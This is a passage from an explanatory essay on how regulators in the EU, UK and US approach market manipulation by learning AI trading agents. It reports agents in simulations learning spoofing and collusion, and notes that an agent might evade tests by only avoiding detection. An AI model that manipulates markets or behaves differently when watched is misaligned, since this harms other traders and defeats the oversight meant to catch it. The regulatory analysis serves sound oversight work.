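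EU rules are more specific about algorithms. Firms must test them, monitor their orders for signs of market abuse and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Firms' controls must also prevent any use of them that would break the Market Abuse Regulation. These duties already apply, whether a person wrote the strategy or a program learned it.

In *Monsters in the deep*, Jonathan Hall (2024) argues that a manager who chooses a complex network over a simpler program must answer for the difference. He says it is no excuse that the network behaved differently from a simplified explanation of it. Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, but he was giving his own opinion.

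Hall also mentions a safer alternative. He understands that some firms already use deep learning to search for trading signals, then put those signals into simpler, more predictable programs. This removes much of the agent's freedom to discover spoofing, but it also weakens the reason for using reinforcement learning.

A duty to use reasonable controls is weak because nobody has settled what counts as reasonable for a learning agent. Byrd's remedies, for example, lowered the agents' spoofing scores but still left other traders with heavy losses. A firm with such test results could argue that it had been careful. Hall recommends testing an agent in simulated markets with other agents and in deliberately difficult scenarios, and checking it again after it has learned more. Hall also wants firms to check that an agent follows the rules for their own sake, since one that only avoids getting caught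 could pass an ordinary test.

### Should liability depend on intent?

In a 2021 draft, Michael Barr, Gabriel Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman argue for redefining manipulation by conduct and for making brokers and exchanges do more to prevent it. The draft draws on the experiments with benchmark manipulation.

Hall suggests that firms train their agents to respect the regulatory rule book, possibly by adapting a method that the AI company Anthropic developed for language models. Conduct-based rules about order sizes, timing and cancellations are much easier to turn into a training penalty than the American spoofing ban, which depends on intent, because a record of orders doesn't show what the trader intended.

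Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl put more stress on opacity in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021). They argue that intent and causation are both hard to prove when nobody can explain an algorithm's decisions. Changing the definition of manipulation would remove the need to prove intent, but a regulator might still struggle to show that the agent's orders moved a price. The EU's rule partly avoids this problem too, because it covers orders that are likely to mislead.

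Trading firms have long objected that liability without intent would catch honest traders. When the CFTC was preparing its guidance, an industry group gave the example of a trader who places a larger order than necessary to be sure of covering a risk, then cancels the rest. This can look like spoofing. The exchange operator CME added that firms trading in milliseconds cannot study market conditions before every order. The CFTC refused to require an intent to manipulate, but it kept the requirement that the trader intended to cancel.

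The objection has some merit because honest orders vastly outnumber false ones. Byrd's recogniser wrongly flagged about 69 sequences per million. If only ten per million were spoofing and the recogniser caught them all, about seven out of eight alarms would be false. Automatic fines based on these alarms would give market makers a good reason to offer fewer shares or widen their spreads.

But a rule can drop the intent requirement without making fines automatic. A regulator can investigate before acting, and a firm can explain its orders. Europe's Market Abuse Regulation, which has such a rule, has not driven algorithmic market makers out, though it may have made them more cautious, which is harder to measure.

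Liability without intent is easiest to justify when the penalty is a fine, because only the firm can change how it trains and tests its agent. The firm also keeps the profit, so fines must be large enough to make up for the schemes that regulators miss. If regulators catch one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $14 million to deter a scheme like Coscia's, unless the firm faced other costs. Prison is harder to justify for someone who neither knew about the spoofing nor ignored an obvious danger.

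### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

In his 2024 speech, Hall described the dangers as future possibilities, not something he had seen in markets. He feared that an agent rewarded for profit might learn to worsen a market shock because instability was profitable, and he cited the simulations of colluding traders. He also mentioned a Dutch survey, which found that trading firms mainly used simple statistical models rather than neural networks, although most thought reinforcement learning was promising.

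In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank would watch for changes and respond if necessary. The committee later accused it of waiting to see what happened. The Bank rejected the criticism in April 2026 and said it was running simulations and planned to test whether AI agents would herd, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

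Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further at the end of June. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said AI abilities were growing faster than before and that the Bank had been surprised that spring. Seers (2026) reported Breeden's view that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent does. This was a change for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Breeden also said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks.

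She believed a person must answer for each model, according to *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. The article also reported that the Bank was studying herding with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

One idea under consideration was a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. American stock exchanges already pause trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day, and EU firms must be able to shut down their own algorithms. A market-wide switch might contain a crash, but it would not prevent spoofing in a calm market.

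The Bank's warnings had grown stronger by November 2026, when Hall said that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, whether alone or in groups. Its summary linked these developments to cyber and operational risks but did not describe a case of market manipulation.

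Seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the SEC on 23 June 2026 about brokers that let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. The letter has no legal force, but Finder reports that the lawmakers asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. They asked when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether current rules can apply to these products. They also urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour.

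The lawmakers worried that brokers could avoid their normal duties by calling the agents third-party tools. Robinhood's disclaimer may settle who pays for a bad investment, but a contract with a customer cannot cancel a broker's duties under the market access rule. If an agent spoofed when its customer had only asked it to make money, the SEC could still examine whether the broker had adequate controls.
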